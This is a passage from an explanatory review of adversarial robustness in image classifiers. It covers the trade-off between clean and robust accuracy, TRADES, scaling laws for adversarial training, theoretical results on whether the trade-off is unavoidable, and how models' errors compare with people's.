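These averages probably understate how much training for robustness lowers accuracy. Bunzel took the ordinary models' accuracies from papers and model collections rather than training the models himself, and for ImageNet he chose the original training recipes over later, better ones. Many of the robust models had newer recipes or extra data. A fair test would train both versions on the same images with the same recipe, and add the attack to the training of only one.

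Bunzel's headline figures are larger, up to 29.5 points on CIFAR-100, because they measure the accuracy gap between each robust model and the best ordinary model of any kind. That may be the right comparison for a company choosing which model to deploy. But it is less informative about the effect of adversarial training, since the best ordinary model also has a different architecture and was often trained on far more data.

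### Larger budgets cost more

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, trained networks against attackers of different strengths on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet. With the full training sets, networks trained against stronger attackers were less accurate on unattacked images. Mixing unattacked images into each training batch didn't prevent this.

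Tsipras and colleagues also found, however, that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when the networks had few training images, especially on MNIST. The attacked copies acted as extra training data, from which the network learned to ignore differences that don't matter for the task. As the number of images grew, the benefit shrank and then became a loss. They argued that the loss is not just a defect of current training methods, and proved that it is unavoidable in an artificial task that the next section describes.

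*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports figures for a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 that show how steep the decline can be. The network was trained with a one-step attack, which takes little compute, so its accuracies are lower than those of the best robust models. The last column compares them with the accuracy of RobustBench's ordinary model, which was trained differently, so those differences are approximate.

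| Training budget (ℓ∞) | Clean accuracy | Below the ordinary model by |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.0% | 6 points |
| 4/255 | 85.7% | 9 points |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 15 points |
| 12/255 | 71.1% | 24 points |

Robust accuracy, measured at each network's own training budget, also fell, from 76.1% at 2/255 to 32.1% at 12/255. The network trained for the largest budget lost the most accuracy on clean images and still misclassified about two thirds of the attacked ones.

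The same source shows that a small loss of clean accuracy can mean that the defence did not work. When the network was trained against the plain fast gradient sign method at 12/255, its clean accuracy was 80.2%, nine points higher than in the table, but its robust accuracy was zero. It had learned to withstand only the single-step attack used in training, a failure called catastrophic overfitting.

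### TRADES and the weight β

The min-max training of Mądry and colleagues minimises the loss on attacked images only. The budget is its main control over the balance between the two accuracies. In 2019 Zhang, Yu and colleagues introduced a training loss called TRADES that adds a separate control. It starts from a simple way of dividing up the errors a model makes under attack:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

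Clean error is the share of images the model gets wrong with no attack. Boundary error is the share it gets right but that are close enough to the boundary between two categories for an attack within the budget to push them across. Zhang's CIFAR-10 network has 84.9% clean and 53.1% robust accuracy in RobustBench. Out of 100 images, it gets about 15 wrong with no attack, and an attack can make it misclassify about 32 of the other 85.

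TRADES has one term for each kind of error:

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ) ]

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image x with label y. In the second, p(x) is the list of probabilities that the network assigns to the categories, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists are identical and grows as they differ more. The attacker looks for the change δ that moves the network's answer furthest from its answer on the clean image. The second term penalises this instability whether or not the network's answer on the clean image is correct.

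The weight β sets how much clean loss can rise in exchange for a given gain in stability. Suppose training could end at either of two networks, whichever has the lower total of clean loss plus β times instability. Network A has a clean loss of 0.30 and an instability of 0.20, while network B has 0.45 and 0.15. With β = 1 the totals are 0.50 for A and 0.60 for B, so training produces A, which does better on clean images. With β = 5 they are 1.30 and 1.20, so training produces B. The totals are equal at β = 3, where B's 0.05 reduction in instability, multiplied by 3, offsets its extra 0.15 of clean loss.

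At β = 0, the formula is ordinary training. If β is very high, the easiest solution is a network that gives every picture the same answer, which makes it immune to attack but useless. Practical values lie in between, and Bartoldson and colleagues used β = 5 for the CIFAR-10 models described below.

### Among robust models, both accuracies rise together

Reznik and colleagues collected 17 robust ImageNet models from RobustBench for their comparison with human judgements. All were evaluated at 4/255 on the same 1,000 images. The table groups the models by architecture and training recipe, with the smallest model first in each row.

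| Models | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T, S, B and L | 73.4, 75.0, 77.1, 78.1% | 50.1, 53.6, 58.5, 60.5% |
| ViT-S and B | 73.4, 76.8% | 49.5, 56.0% |
| XCiT-S, M and L | 74.5, 75.3, 75.8% | 43.1, 47.0, 49.6% |
| Swin-B and L, first recipe | 77.6, 79.0% | 57.7, 61.4% |
| Swin-B and L, second recipe | 79.1, 79.6% | 53.1, 55.5% |
| Swin-B, third recipe | 75.3% | 38.8% |
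| WideResNet-50-2, two recipes | 69.6, 70.5% | 42.4, 40.0% |
| RaWideResNet-101-2 | 74.6% | 49.6% |

Ranking the 17 models on both columns gives a Spearman correlation of 0.73. In each of the five rows where only network size changes, the larger network is better on both measures.

Part of any correlation between clean and robust accuracy is automatic, because robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy. Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy, as Hesse and colleagues did, removes this effect and gives the share of correct answers a model keeps under attack. The small ConvNeXt keeps 68% and the large one keeps 77%. Across all 17 models, the correlation between clean accuracy and this share is 0.61, so more accurate models also tend to keep a larger share of their correct answers.

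The 17 models come from only eight papers, with six from a single paper, so they are far from 17 independent observations. They also cover a narrow range. Reznik and colleagues considered only the top 24 models on the leaderboard and left out seven related to models used elsewhere in their study. The correlation rises to 0.91 over all 29 robust ImageNet models in RobustBench's table, including the weaker and older ones, and is also 0.91 over the 20 CIFAR-10 models trained to withstand ℓ2 attacks.

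Adversarial training can reduce each model's accuracy even when accuracy and robustness are positively correlated across models, as two pairs of ImageNet models show. Adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 76.5% to 64.0%. Liu and colleagues measured between 83.4% and 85.1% for ordinary versions of Swin-B and 76.2% for their adversarially trained version, a loss of between 7 and 9 points. But the robust Swin-B is still more accurate than the robust ResNet-50 and also more robust, at 56.2% against 35.0%, so accuracy and robustness rise together if only the two robust models are compared.

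The line goes up because the models differ mainly in size, architecture, pretraining and recipe, and improvements in these can raise both clean accuracy and robustness. The budget, which is one of the settings that trade clean accuracy for robustness, is the same for all 17 models. If someone trained a single architecture with increasing values of β, the points would probably slope down.

The table shows a trace of this downward slope. The second Swin-L recipe gives 0.6 points more clean accuracy than the first but 5.9 points less robust accuracy, and the two versions of Swin-B show the same pattern. So clean accuracy helps to identify the more robust models across the whole leaderboard, but among the most robust ones, a model with higher clean accuracy can be less robust.

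### More data and larger networks

Extra training images have reduced the accuracy lost to robustness training more clearly than any change to the loss function. The following RobustBench entries all use WideResNet-70-16, a network with about 267 million parameters, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Training images | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 2020 | 85.3% | 57.1% |
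| CIFAR-10 and extra photographs | 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| CIFAR-10 and 100 million generated images | 2021 | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| CIFAR-10 and images from a better generator | 2023 | 93.3% | 70.7% |

From the first row to the last, clean accuracy rises by 8 points and robust accuracy by 13.6. Other parts of the recipe also changed over those three years, so the extra photographs don't account for the whole gain. But the two 2020 rows come from the same paper, and in that comparison the photographs added 5.8 points of clean accuracy and 8.7 points of robust accuracy.

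The generated images come from diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic pictures. A network can learn to correctly classify attacked versions of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and still fail on attacked versions of new ones. Adding generated images to the training set helps because it makes it harder for the network to succeed by memorising.

Using a larger network also helps, mainly by improving robustness. With the 2021 images, a small 18-layer network has 87.4% clean and 58.5% robust accuracy, compared with 88.7% and 66.1% for the WideResNet. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of the robust models in Bunzel's survey rose from 62.6% for 2019 models to 77.4% for 2024 models, as transformers and modern convolutional networks replaced ResNet-50.

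### Scaling laws for adversarial training

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to estimate how robust networks could become with more data and more parameters. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images, and varied the images' quality by running the generators for more or fewer steps. They measured quality by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images that is zero when the two sets match. FID ranged from 35.5, which is poor, to 1.65.

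They then fitted formulas that predict the loss under attack. One of them, with the exponents renamed here to avoid confusion with the β of TRADES, is

loss = A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. E is what remains when both are unlimited. Worse images raise both B and E, so a larger pile of poor images can't fully replace good ones. The formula predicted the loss for two generators that the team had left out when fitting the quality terms.

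According to the fits, N and D should grow at about the same rate when the images are good. By that standard, the previous record holder, the 2023 WideResNet-70-16 above, was too large for the amount of data it saw. With the same computing budget, the team trained a network less than a third of its size on more images. The smaller network reached 71.6% robust accuracy, about a point more than the record holder, with almost the same clean accuracy. A larger run, with a WideResNet-94-16 and 500 million training samples, reached 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy.

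The outlook for further scaling is poor. The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with perfect images and unlimited computing power. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that getting there would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the top graphics processors of the time. That is roughly a billion times as many operations as their record model took (a little over 10²¹).

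The 90% figure is extrapolated from one family of networks, one dataset and one training method, and it depends on converting a predicted loss into an accuracy. The paper's abstract says that perfect robustness is impossible, but a fitted curve can't establish that. Bartoldson and colleagues do have a second reason to expect a limit. In a small study, people also misidentified some of the attacked images, and their estimated accuracy levelled off at about the same figure.

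The formulas give little information about how much training for robustness lowers clean accuracy, because they predict the TRADES loss, which combines performance on clean and attacked images. β was fixed at 5, and a different value might change the balance between the two.

### What has improved since 2024

In RobustBench's May 2026 tables, the 73.71% was still the highest robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Sources disagree on whether a later method, MeanSparse, beats it. MeanSparse takes a trained network and suppresses small variations in its internal features, on the theory that attacks depend on them more than correct answers do. Bunzel lists a MeanSparse network with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but Croce and colleagues list the same network in RobustBench at 73.10%. RobustBench's figure is probably lower because it reports the lowest accuracy anyone has found, including with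 attacks designed for a particular model, and one of those attacks fooled this network more often than AutoAttack did.

The lack of a new record is weak evidence that progress has stopped. Bunzel notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, and the leaderboard includes only submitted models.

Other methods improve the balance between clean and robust accuracy without setting a new record for robustness. MixedNUTS combines the outputs of an ordinary network and a robust one. On CIFAR-10 it has 95.2% clean accuracy and 69.7% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, where training for robustness usually lowers clean accuracy the most, it reaches 83.1% and 41.8%. The most robust single network on CIFAR-100 has 75.2% and 42.7%, so the mixture gains almost 8 points of clean accuracy and loses less than one point of robust accuracy. However, every image has to pass through two large networks.

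Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, looked for parts of adversarial training that lower accuracy without improving robustness. While training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they picked out the images that the network classified correctly but that a change of 0.8/255, a tenth of the perturbation budget, could make it misclassify. Attacking these images less strongly, or not at all, made almost no difference to robustness, and a mild attack on them improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on the other images badly damaged robustness.

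Their method therefore uses a reduced budget for the fragile images and adds a second term to the loss. The algorithm makes two randomly altered copies of a picture (cropped or flipped, for example), attacks both and blends the results. The network's answer for the blend should match its answers for the two unattacked copies, blended in the same way. This is meant to make the network's internal representation shift gradually as the image changes, even while its final answer stays the same. The "alignment" in the title refers to this, not to agreement with people.

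Wang and colleagues report a better balance between accuracy and robustness than 14 competing methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Their largest network was a WideResNet-28-10, and, as is conventional, they added no outside data. The experiment on fragile images suggests that some of the accuracy usually lost in training for robustness need not be lost, but it does not show how much would still be lost by a much larger network trained on hundreds of millions of images.

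Models that match images with text, such as CLIP, also lose a lot of accuracy when they are trained for robustness. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of making CLIP robust after its original training. The figures below are their averages over 16 image-classification datasets.

| Version of CLIP | Images used to adapt it | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
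|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 69.8% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA (adversarial fine-tuning) | 1.28 million | 49.6% | 48.2% |
| FARE (adversarial fine-tuning) | 1.28 million | 56.2% | 52.8% |
| R-Adapt, version without training | none | 66.2% | 48.4% |
| R-Adapt+ | 2,000 | 67.0% | 57.2% |

Fine-tuning with TeCoA lowers clean accuracy by 20 points, and FARE lowers it by almost 14. R-Adapt+, which Nie and colleagues propose, lowers it by less than 3 and is more robust than either. If R-Adapt+ stays this robust under attacks designed specifically against it, most of the accuracy the earlier methods lost was avoidable. MeanSparse is a reason to wait for such attacks before relying on the robustness figure for R-Adapt+.

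A setting such as β has to be fixed before training, so finding a good balance between clean and robust accuracy can mean training the model several times. In *Tug-of-War No More*, Dong, Qu and colleagues (2026) avoid this by merging task vectors, which are the differences between a model's parameters before and after fine-tuning. Merging lets them adjust the balance after fine-tuning, without another training run.

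## Does theory make the trade-off unavoidable?

Better training methods have reduced how much accuracy a robust model loses, but most robust models still lose some. Theorists have studied whether a perfect method could avoid the loss. One well-known theorem describes a task on which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. A later paper argues that classifying photographs is not like that task. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they start from different assumptions about the data.

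### A task in which accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras and colleagues proved their theorem for an artificial task with two equally common categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. Each input is a list of numbers, called features:

- one strong feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise;
- d weak features, which independently follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean ηy and variance 1.

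With p = 0.95, d = 100 and η = 0.3, a classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 62% of the time. Averaging all 100 weak features leaves the mean at 0.3 but shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to 0.1. The mean is then three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.87% of the time.

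Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to ε. The attacker does the most harm to the average by shifting every weak feature by ε towards the wrong label. With ε = 2η = 0.6, the mean of the average moves from 0.3 to −0.3, and accuracy drops from 99.87% to 0.13%. The classifier that relies on the strong feature keeps its 95% accuracy, because that feature is always +1 or −1 and a change of 0.6 can't reverse its sign.

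A cleverer way of combining the features doesn't help. The theorem covers every possible classifier: if its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then against an attacker with ε ≥ 2η,

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the fraction p / (1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy (δ = 0.01) therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy. At 96% clean accuracy the limit is 76%. At 95% it is 95%, which a classifier that uses only the strong feature achieves.

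The proof uses only the attack just described. After a shift of 2η, the weak features of a +1 input look exactly like those of a −1 input. If the strong feature of the attacked input is right, it points to +1 while the weak features point to −1. An unattacked −1 input whose strong feature is wrong looks the same. The classifier gives both inputs the same label, so whenever it classifies the attacked input correctly, it gets the unattacked one wrong.

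The strong feature is wrong in 5% of unattacked inputs. A classifier with 99% accuracy is wrong on 1% of all unattacked inputs, so it can be wrong on at most a fifth of that 5%. Under attack, it is then right on at most a fifth of the 95% of inputs whose strong feature is right, or 19% of all inputs. If it made some of its mistakes on unattacked inputs whose strong feature is right, this limit would be even lower.

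More data wouldn't change this, because the limit applies even to a classifier that knows the distribution perfectly. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that, for a type of linear classifier and a slightly larger η, adversarial training finds the robust solution. This solution gives the weak features zero weight and has accuracy p with or without an attack. Ordinary training produces a classifier with above 99% clean accuracy and below 1% robust accuracy.

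Several recent papers find the same pattern in other artificial settings. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) analyses a setting where each category has more than one useful feature. Learning an additional feature always lowers the clean training error but can raise the error under attack, so adversarial training may not favour learning it. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) describes a toy network trained on data that included 70 features designed to be fragile. Adversarial training dropped exactly those 70, even in settings where ordinary training kept every feature. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) proves that, in a two-category task with normal and hard examples, adding the hard ones to adversarial training raises clean accuracy on hard test examples but lowers robust accuracy on them.

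In all these cases the researchers built the fragile features, or the hard examples, into the data. Tsipras and colleagues' best evidence from real images comes from a linear classifier that separates handwritten fives from sevens. After ordinary training, the classifier gave weight even to pixels only slightly correlated with the label, but after adversarial training it ignored every pixel below a certain correlation. That fits the theory, but telling two digits apart with a linear rule is much simpler than recognising objects in photographs.

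### The argument from separated classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that photographs lack the overlap between categories that the theorem depends on. They call a dataset r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. For such data, there is always a classifier that is both perfectly accurate and robust to every change up to r.

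The proof uses a classifier that assigns each image to the class with the nearest member, counting every image that could belong to the class and not just those in a training set. If an attacker moves a picture of a cat by less than r, the altered picture is still less than r from the original. Every picture of a dog was at least 2r from the original, so it is more than r from the altered picture, and the nearest class is still "cat".

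The team then measured the smallest ℓ∞ distances between images of different classes in four datasets, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The datasets include SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet categories into a few broad ones, such as dogs and birds.

| Dataset | Twice the usual budget | Between two training images | Between a test and a training image |
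|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.200 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

With a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels set aside by Yang and colleagues, the distances in every row are more than twice the budget. The budget for Restricted ImageNet is unusually small, but the measured distance is also more than twice the common budget of 4/255. However, Restricted ImageNet puts all dogs in one class, so the figure doesn't cover the distance between two breeds, which full ImageNet treats as different classes.

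Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. They acknowledged a gap in their argument, because the theorem covers every image a class could contain but the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. They expected close pairs of images from different classes to be too rare to matter.

The gap is larger than that suggests, because data from the Tsipras task would pass the same test. With the values used above, two inputs drawn at random from opposite categories count as too close only if no feature differs by more than 2ε, or 1.2. The chance of this is about 0.56 for a single weak feature and about 10⁻²⁵ for all 100. A dataset of 50,000 inputs has roughly 600 million pairs from opposite categories, so almost certainly none would be that close. The dataset would look well separated because inputs with many features nearly always lie far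 apart, whether or not their categories overlap. Yet the theorem rules out a classifier for this task that is both accurate and robust.

Yang and colleagues also object that the theorem applies only when the budget is at least as large as the distance between the two categories' means, while real budgets are much smaller than the distances in the table. But the table gives distances between individual examples, and a feature's averages in the two categories can be very close even when every cat differs greatly from every dog.

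A simpler argument that a classifier can be both accurate and robust is that people are both. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, point out that attackers are supposed to make changes too small for people to notice, and such changes can't affect a person's answer. Tsipras and colleagues object that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models use fragile features that people ignore. In that case, people would resemble the classifier that uses only the strong feature, which is robust but can't exceed 95% accuracy.

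### How the budget decides the matter

Whether the trade-off appears in the Tsipras task depends on the attack budget, ε. The attack lowers the mean of the averaged weak features from 0.3 to 0.3 − ε, which gives the following accuracies.

| Budget ε | Average of the weak features | Strong feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.87% | 95% |
| 0.06 | 99.2% | 95% |
| 0.15 | 93.3% | 95% |
| 0.30 | 50% | 95% |
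| 0.60 | 0.13% | 95% |

At a budget of 0.06, the averaging classifier is more accurate than the strong feature with or without an attack, and robustness hardly reduces accuracy. The conflict between accuracy and robustness begins at about 0.14, where averaging under attack becomes less accurate than the strong feature.

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, proved a general result of this kind for tasks with two categories. They compared the Bayes classifier, which has the best possible clean accuracy, to the classifier that does best under attack. If the Bayes classifier's boundary between the categories is smooth, the robust classifier's boundary lies within a constant times ε of it. If the Bayes boundary has corners, the bound is a constant times √ε. As ε shrinks, the most robust classifier therefore approaches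 the most accurate one.

The result assumes that a classifier's boundary can take any shape, that the probability of each category changes gradually near the boundary, and that one category clearly overtakes the other as an input crosses it. The theorem above applies to every classifier, although Morris and colleagues describe the Tsipras result as one about linear classifiers, which would suggest that a flexible network could avoid the trade-off.

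The constants depend on the data, so the result doesn't show how much accuracy a model must lose at a budget of 8/255. Morris and colleagues also prove a version for finite datasets, but it requires more than about (1/ε)^(1.5d) examples. For CIFAR-10, where each image contains 3,072 values, the required number of examples has thousands of digits.

For a fixed budget, the loss can persist however much training data there is, even in a fairly natural setting. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies simplified transformers that receive some labelled examples as part of the input and then classify a new one, where the inputs in each category form a bell-shaped cloud. The paper proves that, outside one special case, adversarial training leaves clean accuracy a fixed amount below the best possible, even with unlimited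 training tasks and examples. This gap depends on the budget, so the result is compatible with that of Morris and colleagues.

### Why training may not find a classifier that exists

Even if an accurate and robust classifier for photographs exists, training did not produce one in Yang and colleagues' own experiments. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.8% of the training images correctly, and about 93% under a ten-step PGD attack. On test images, the figures were 83.5% and 43.5%.

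Dropout narrowed these gaps. It randomly switches off parts of the network during training so that the network relies less on memorised detail. Adding dropout to TRADES at β = 6 raised robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3% and left clean accuracy about the same. On SVHN, the best TRADES network with dropout at β = 3 reached 94.1% clean accuracy, compared with 96.7% for an ordinary network. Yang and colleagues took these results as evidence that the training methods cause the trade-off.

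Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) offered a less hopeful explanation in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*. They accept that separation guarantees that a robust classifier exists, and ask how large a network has to be to represent it. A network with roughly N × d parameters can correctly classify all of N separated training examples under attack, where each example has d numbers. For CIFAR-10 that is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million parameters, fewer than the largest robust networks have.

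Withstanding attacks on new images is much harder. Li and colleagues proved that it may require a number of parameters that grows exponentially with d. This holds for arbitrarily small attack budgets, and even when a flat surface separates the two categories, which makes the task easy without an attacker. If the images vary in only k independent ways, the number grows exponentially with k instead, which may be far smaller but could still be out of reach. These are worst-case results. They show that some separated data require such large networks, but nobody has shown that photographs do.

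Another theory, the law of robustness, concerns how sharply a model's output must change between training examples. Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021 that a model that fits noisy training data closely needs about N × d parameters to be smooth, where N is the number of training examples and d is the number of input values in each. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) extends the law to classifiers whose answers jump from one category to another. It assumes that the labels are partly unpredictable, so every classifier in the family makes some errors on new data. It also assumes that the trained classifier fits its training set better than that. For full-sized ImageNet pictures, N × d is about 200 billion, but the true requirement may be much lower because photographs vary in fewer ways than their number of pixels suggests. The law helps to explain why larger networks are more robust, but it doesn't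 show that robustness lowers clean accuracy.

Even when the best solution is simple and the network can easily represent it, training may take impossibly long to reach it. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) studied a network with two units and two training examples, at −1 and +1. The most robust place for the boundary is 0, halfway between them. They proved that gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, moves the boundary to 0, but that for almost every starting point the remaining distance shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(t), where t is the number of steps. Halving the distance therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. The proof covers ordinary training, without adversarial examples, and adversarial training might be faster.

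### Too little data to learn robustness

Unlimited data doesn't remove the trade-off in the Tsipras task. Other theorists have studied tasks in which an accurate and robust classifier exists, and learning it mainly requires more examples.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, used two categories whose inputs form bell-shaped clouds around opposite centres. Each of the d numbers in a centre is about 1 in size, and the random variation around it is larger, about d^(1/4). A single labelled example is still enough to learn a linear classifier with 99% clean accuracy, because the small signals in all d numbers add up. Robustness takes more examples, as a rough calculation shows:

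1. Multiply each of n training examples by its label, average them, and use the result as the classifier's weights. Each weight is the true centre value plus leftover noise of about d^(1/4)/√n.
2. On a new, unattacked input, the centre values add about d to the score for the correct category, and the noise mostly cancels out.
3. An attacker who moves every number by ε can make all the noise count against the correct answer. This lowers the score by about ε · d · d^(1/4)/√n.
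4. The attack fails only if this is smaller than d, which requires n to be larger than about ε²√d.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can succeed with many fewer examples. For a fixed perturbation budget, the number of examples needed therefore grows with the square root of the number of input values per picture. That square root is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet.

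The need for extra data depends on the kind of input. If every number in the input is either +1 or −1, rounding each one before classifying it undoes any small attack, and a single training example is again enough. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and Schmidt and colleagues found that adding a rounding step to a network made it far easier to train robustly. On CIFAR-10, where rounding would destroy the picture, their network fitted the attacked training images but reached only 47% accuracy on attacked test images.

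This explains why robust accuracy is low when data are scarce, but it doesn't by itself explain why adversarial training makes a network worse on unattacked images. Raghunathan and colleagues showed how that can happen even when every added example is correctly labelled and a perfect solution exists.

In a simplified version of their example, the true rule is y = x₁ + 2x₃, and x₂ has no effect. The learner is first trained on one example, x = (0, 0, 1) with y = 2. Many rules fit it, and the learner uses the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, a common simplification of what training does. Its weights are (0, 0, 2), so only the first, which should be 1, is wrong. The learner is then retrained with a second, correctly labelled example added, x = (1, 1, 0) with y = 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (0.5, 0.5, 2). The first weight has improved, but the second, which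 was correct, is now wrong by 0.5.

Whether the new rule is better depends on how much each input varies in practice. If x₁ has variance 1 and x₂ has variance 10, adding the example raises the average squared error on new data from 1 × 1² = 1 to 1 × 0.5² + 10 × 0.5² = 2.75. The added example was correct, but fitting it halved the error in the weight on x₁ and introduced an equal error in the weight on x₂, which varies more. Adversarial training also adds correctly labelled examples, the attacked copies, and can increase error in the same way. The increase disappears when there are enough examples to determine every weight.

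If this is what happens in real networks, the accuracy lost to adversarial training should shrink as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues found that it did on CIFAR-10. This seems to contradict Tsipras and colleagues, who saw the loss appear only as the training set grew. A 2020 theoretical analysis by Min and colleagues, which the Raghunathan paper discusses, allows for both results. It found that the gap between robust and ordinary training first grows with more data and then shrinks to zero if attacks are weak, but remains if they are strong enough to change the correct answer.

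The extra data don't need labels. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) shows that, in the task Schmidt and colleagues studied, unlabelled examples can replace labelled ones with only a constant-factor increase in number. Raghunathan and colleagues studied robust self-training, which trains an ordinary model on the labelled images, uses it to label many more, and then trains a robust model on both sets. The ordinary model's labels on the additional images keep the robust model close to predictions that were already correct. The researchers proved that, for linear prediction with noise-free labels and unlimited unlabelled data, the robust model's clean error is never higher than the ordinary model's, and that attacks can't increase the robust model's error.

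They also tested the method on CIFAR-10, with 500,000 unlabelled photographs, a WideResNet-28-10 and a 20-step gradient-based attack at 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, with the unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial, with the unlabelled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
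| TRADES, with the unlabelled images | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The unlabelled images reduced the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training from 7.9 points to 3.4. But an ordinary network can also use these images, and when both networks did, the gap was 4.6 points. So a shortage of data accounts for a good part of the loss on CIFAR-10. The rest could come from fragile features, as in the Tsipras task, or from still having too few images or too small a network. The theorems don't show which.

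## Do more accurate models agree more with people?

If more accurate models also agreed more with people, accuracy alone could produce a link between human agreement and robustness. They do agree more on some measures, but not on others. As accuracy rises, models' mistakes become somewhat more like people's. But their measurements of how similar pictures are either get barely closer to people's judgements or move further from them, and the most accurate models rely less on the parts of an image that people use.

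### Mistakes on distorted images

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) is the largest laboratory comparison of the mistakes made by people and models. It tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes, and photographs with added noise or reduced contrast. The people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose one of 16 everyday categories, such as chair or dog, making 85,120 judgements in total. Accuracy in this study means accuracy on the altered pictures, not clean accuracy.

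Across the 52 models, accuracy and error consistency with people, both averaged over the 17 sets, had a Spearman correlation of about 0.55. Accuracy predicted error consistency almost perfectly on five sets (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred photographs), but on the other 12, the more accurate models had no higher error consistency than the rest.

People were more accurate than the models on the five sets, while models had overtaken people on the 12. Part of the split may therefore arise because κ depends on accuracy. If a person is right on 90% of images, improving a model from 60% to 80% accuracy raises the highest possible κ from 0.29 to 0.62. If the person is right on only 70%, improving a model from 70% to 90% lowers it from 1 to 0.41.

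Geirhos and colleagues found that training on more data than standard ImageNet was the best predictor of human-like mistakes. But some of their models show that the number of images matters less than this finding suggests.

| Model | Training images | Accuracy on altered pictures | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 1.3 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| ResNet-50, BiT-M version | 14 million | 65.4% | 0.240 |
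| ResNet-50, SWSL version | 940 million | 67.7% | 0.211 |
| ViT-L | 1.3 million | 70.6% | 0.222 |
| ViT-L | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.206 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |

The ResNet-50 trained on 940 million images has nearly the same error consistency as the standard one, and the ViT-L trained on more data does slightly worse. CLIP has the highest error consistency in the study. Noisy Student, which learned from labels that another network predicted, has one of the lowest, although it is by far the most accurate model.

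To find out why CLIP does so well, the researchers relabelled ImageNet with CLIP's answers and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels, but this brought little improvement. A version of CLIP built on a ResNet-50 also did badly on most of the altered pictures, so CLIP's training method isn't enough on its own. The advantage seems to come from combining that method with a transformer.

The training images affect which mistakes a model makes. On edge drawings, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, two different networks trained on ImageNet, had an error consistency of 0.68. Two ResNet-50s had an error consistency of only 0.10 when one of them was trained on ImageNet pictures repainted in various artistic styles. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same pictures learn the same shortcuts, meaning cues that predict the label in that dataset but not in general.

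Models have since become more accurate on distorted images. *LAION-C* (2025), a test with new distortions designed for models trained on web-scale data, found that the best models match or slightly outperform people. Further gains in accuracy may therefore barely increase error consistency, as on the 12 sets above.

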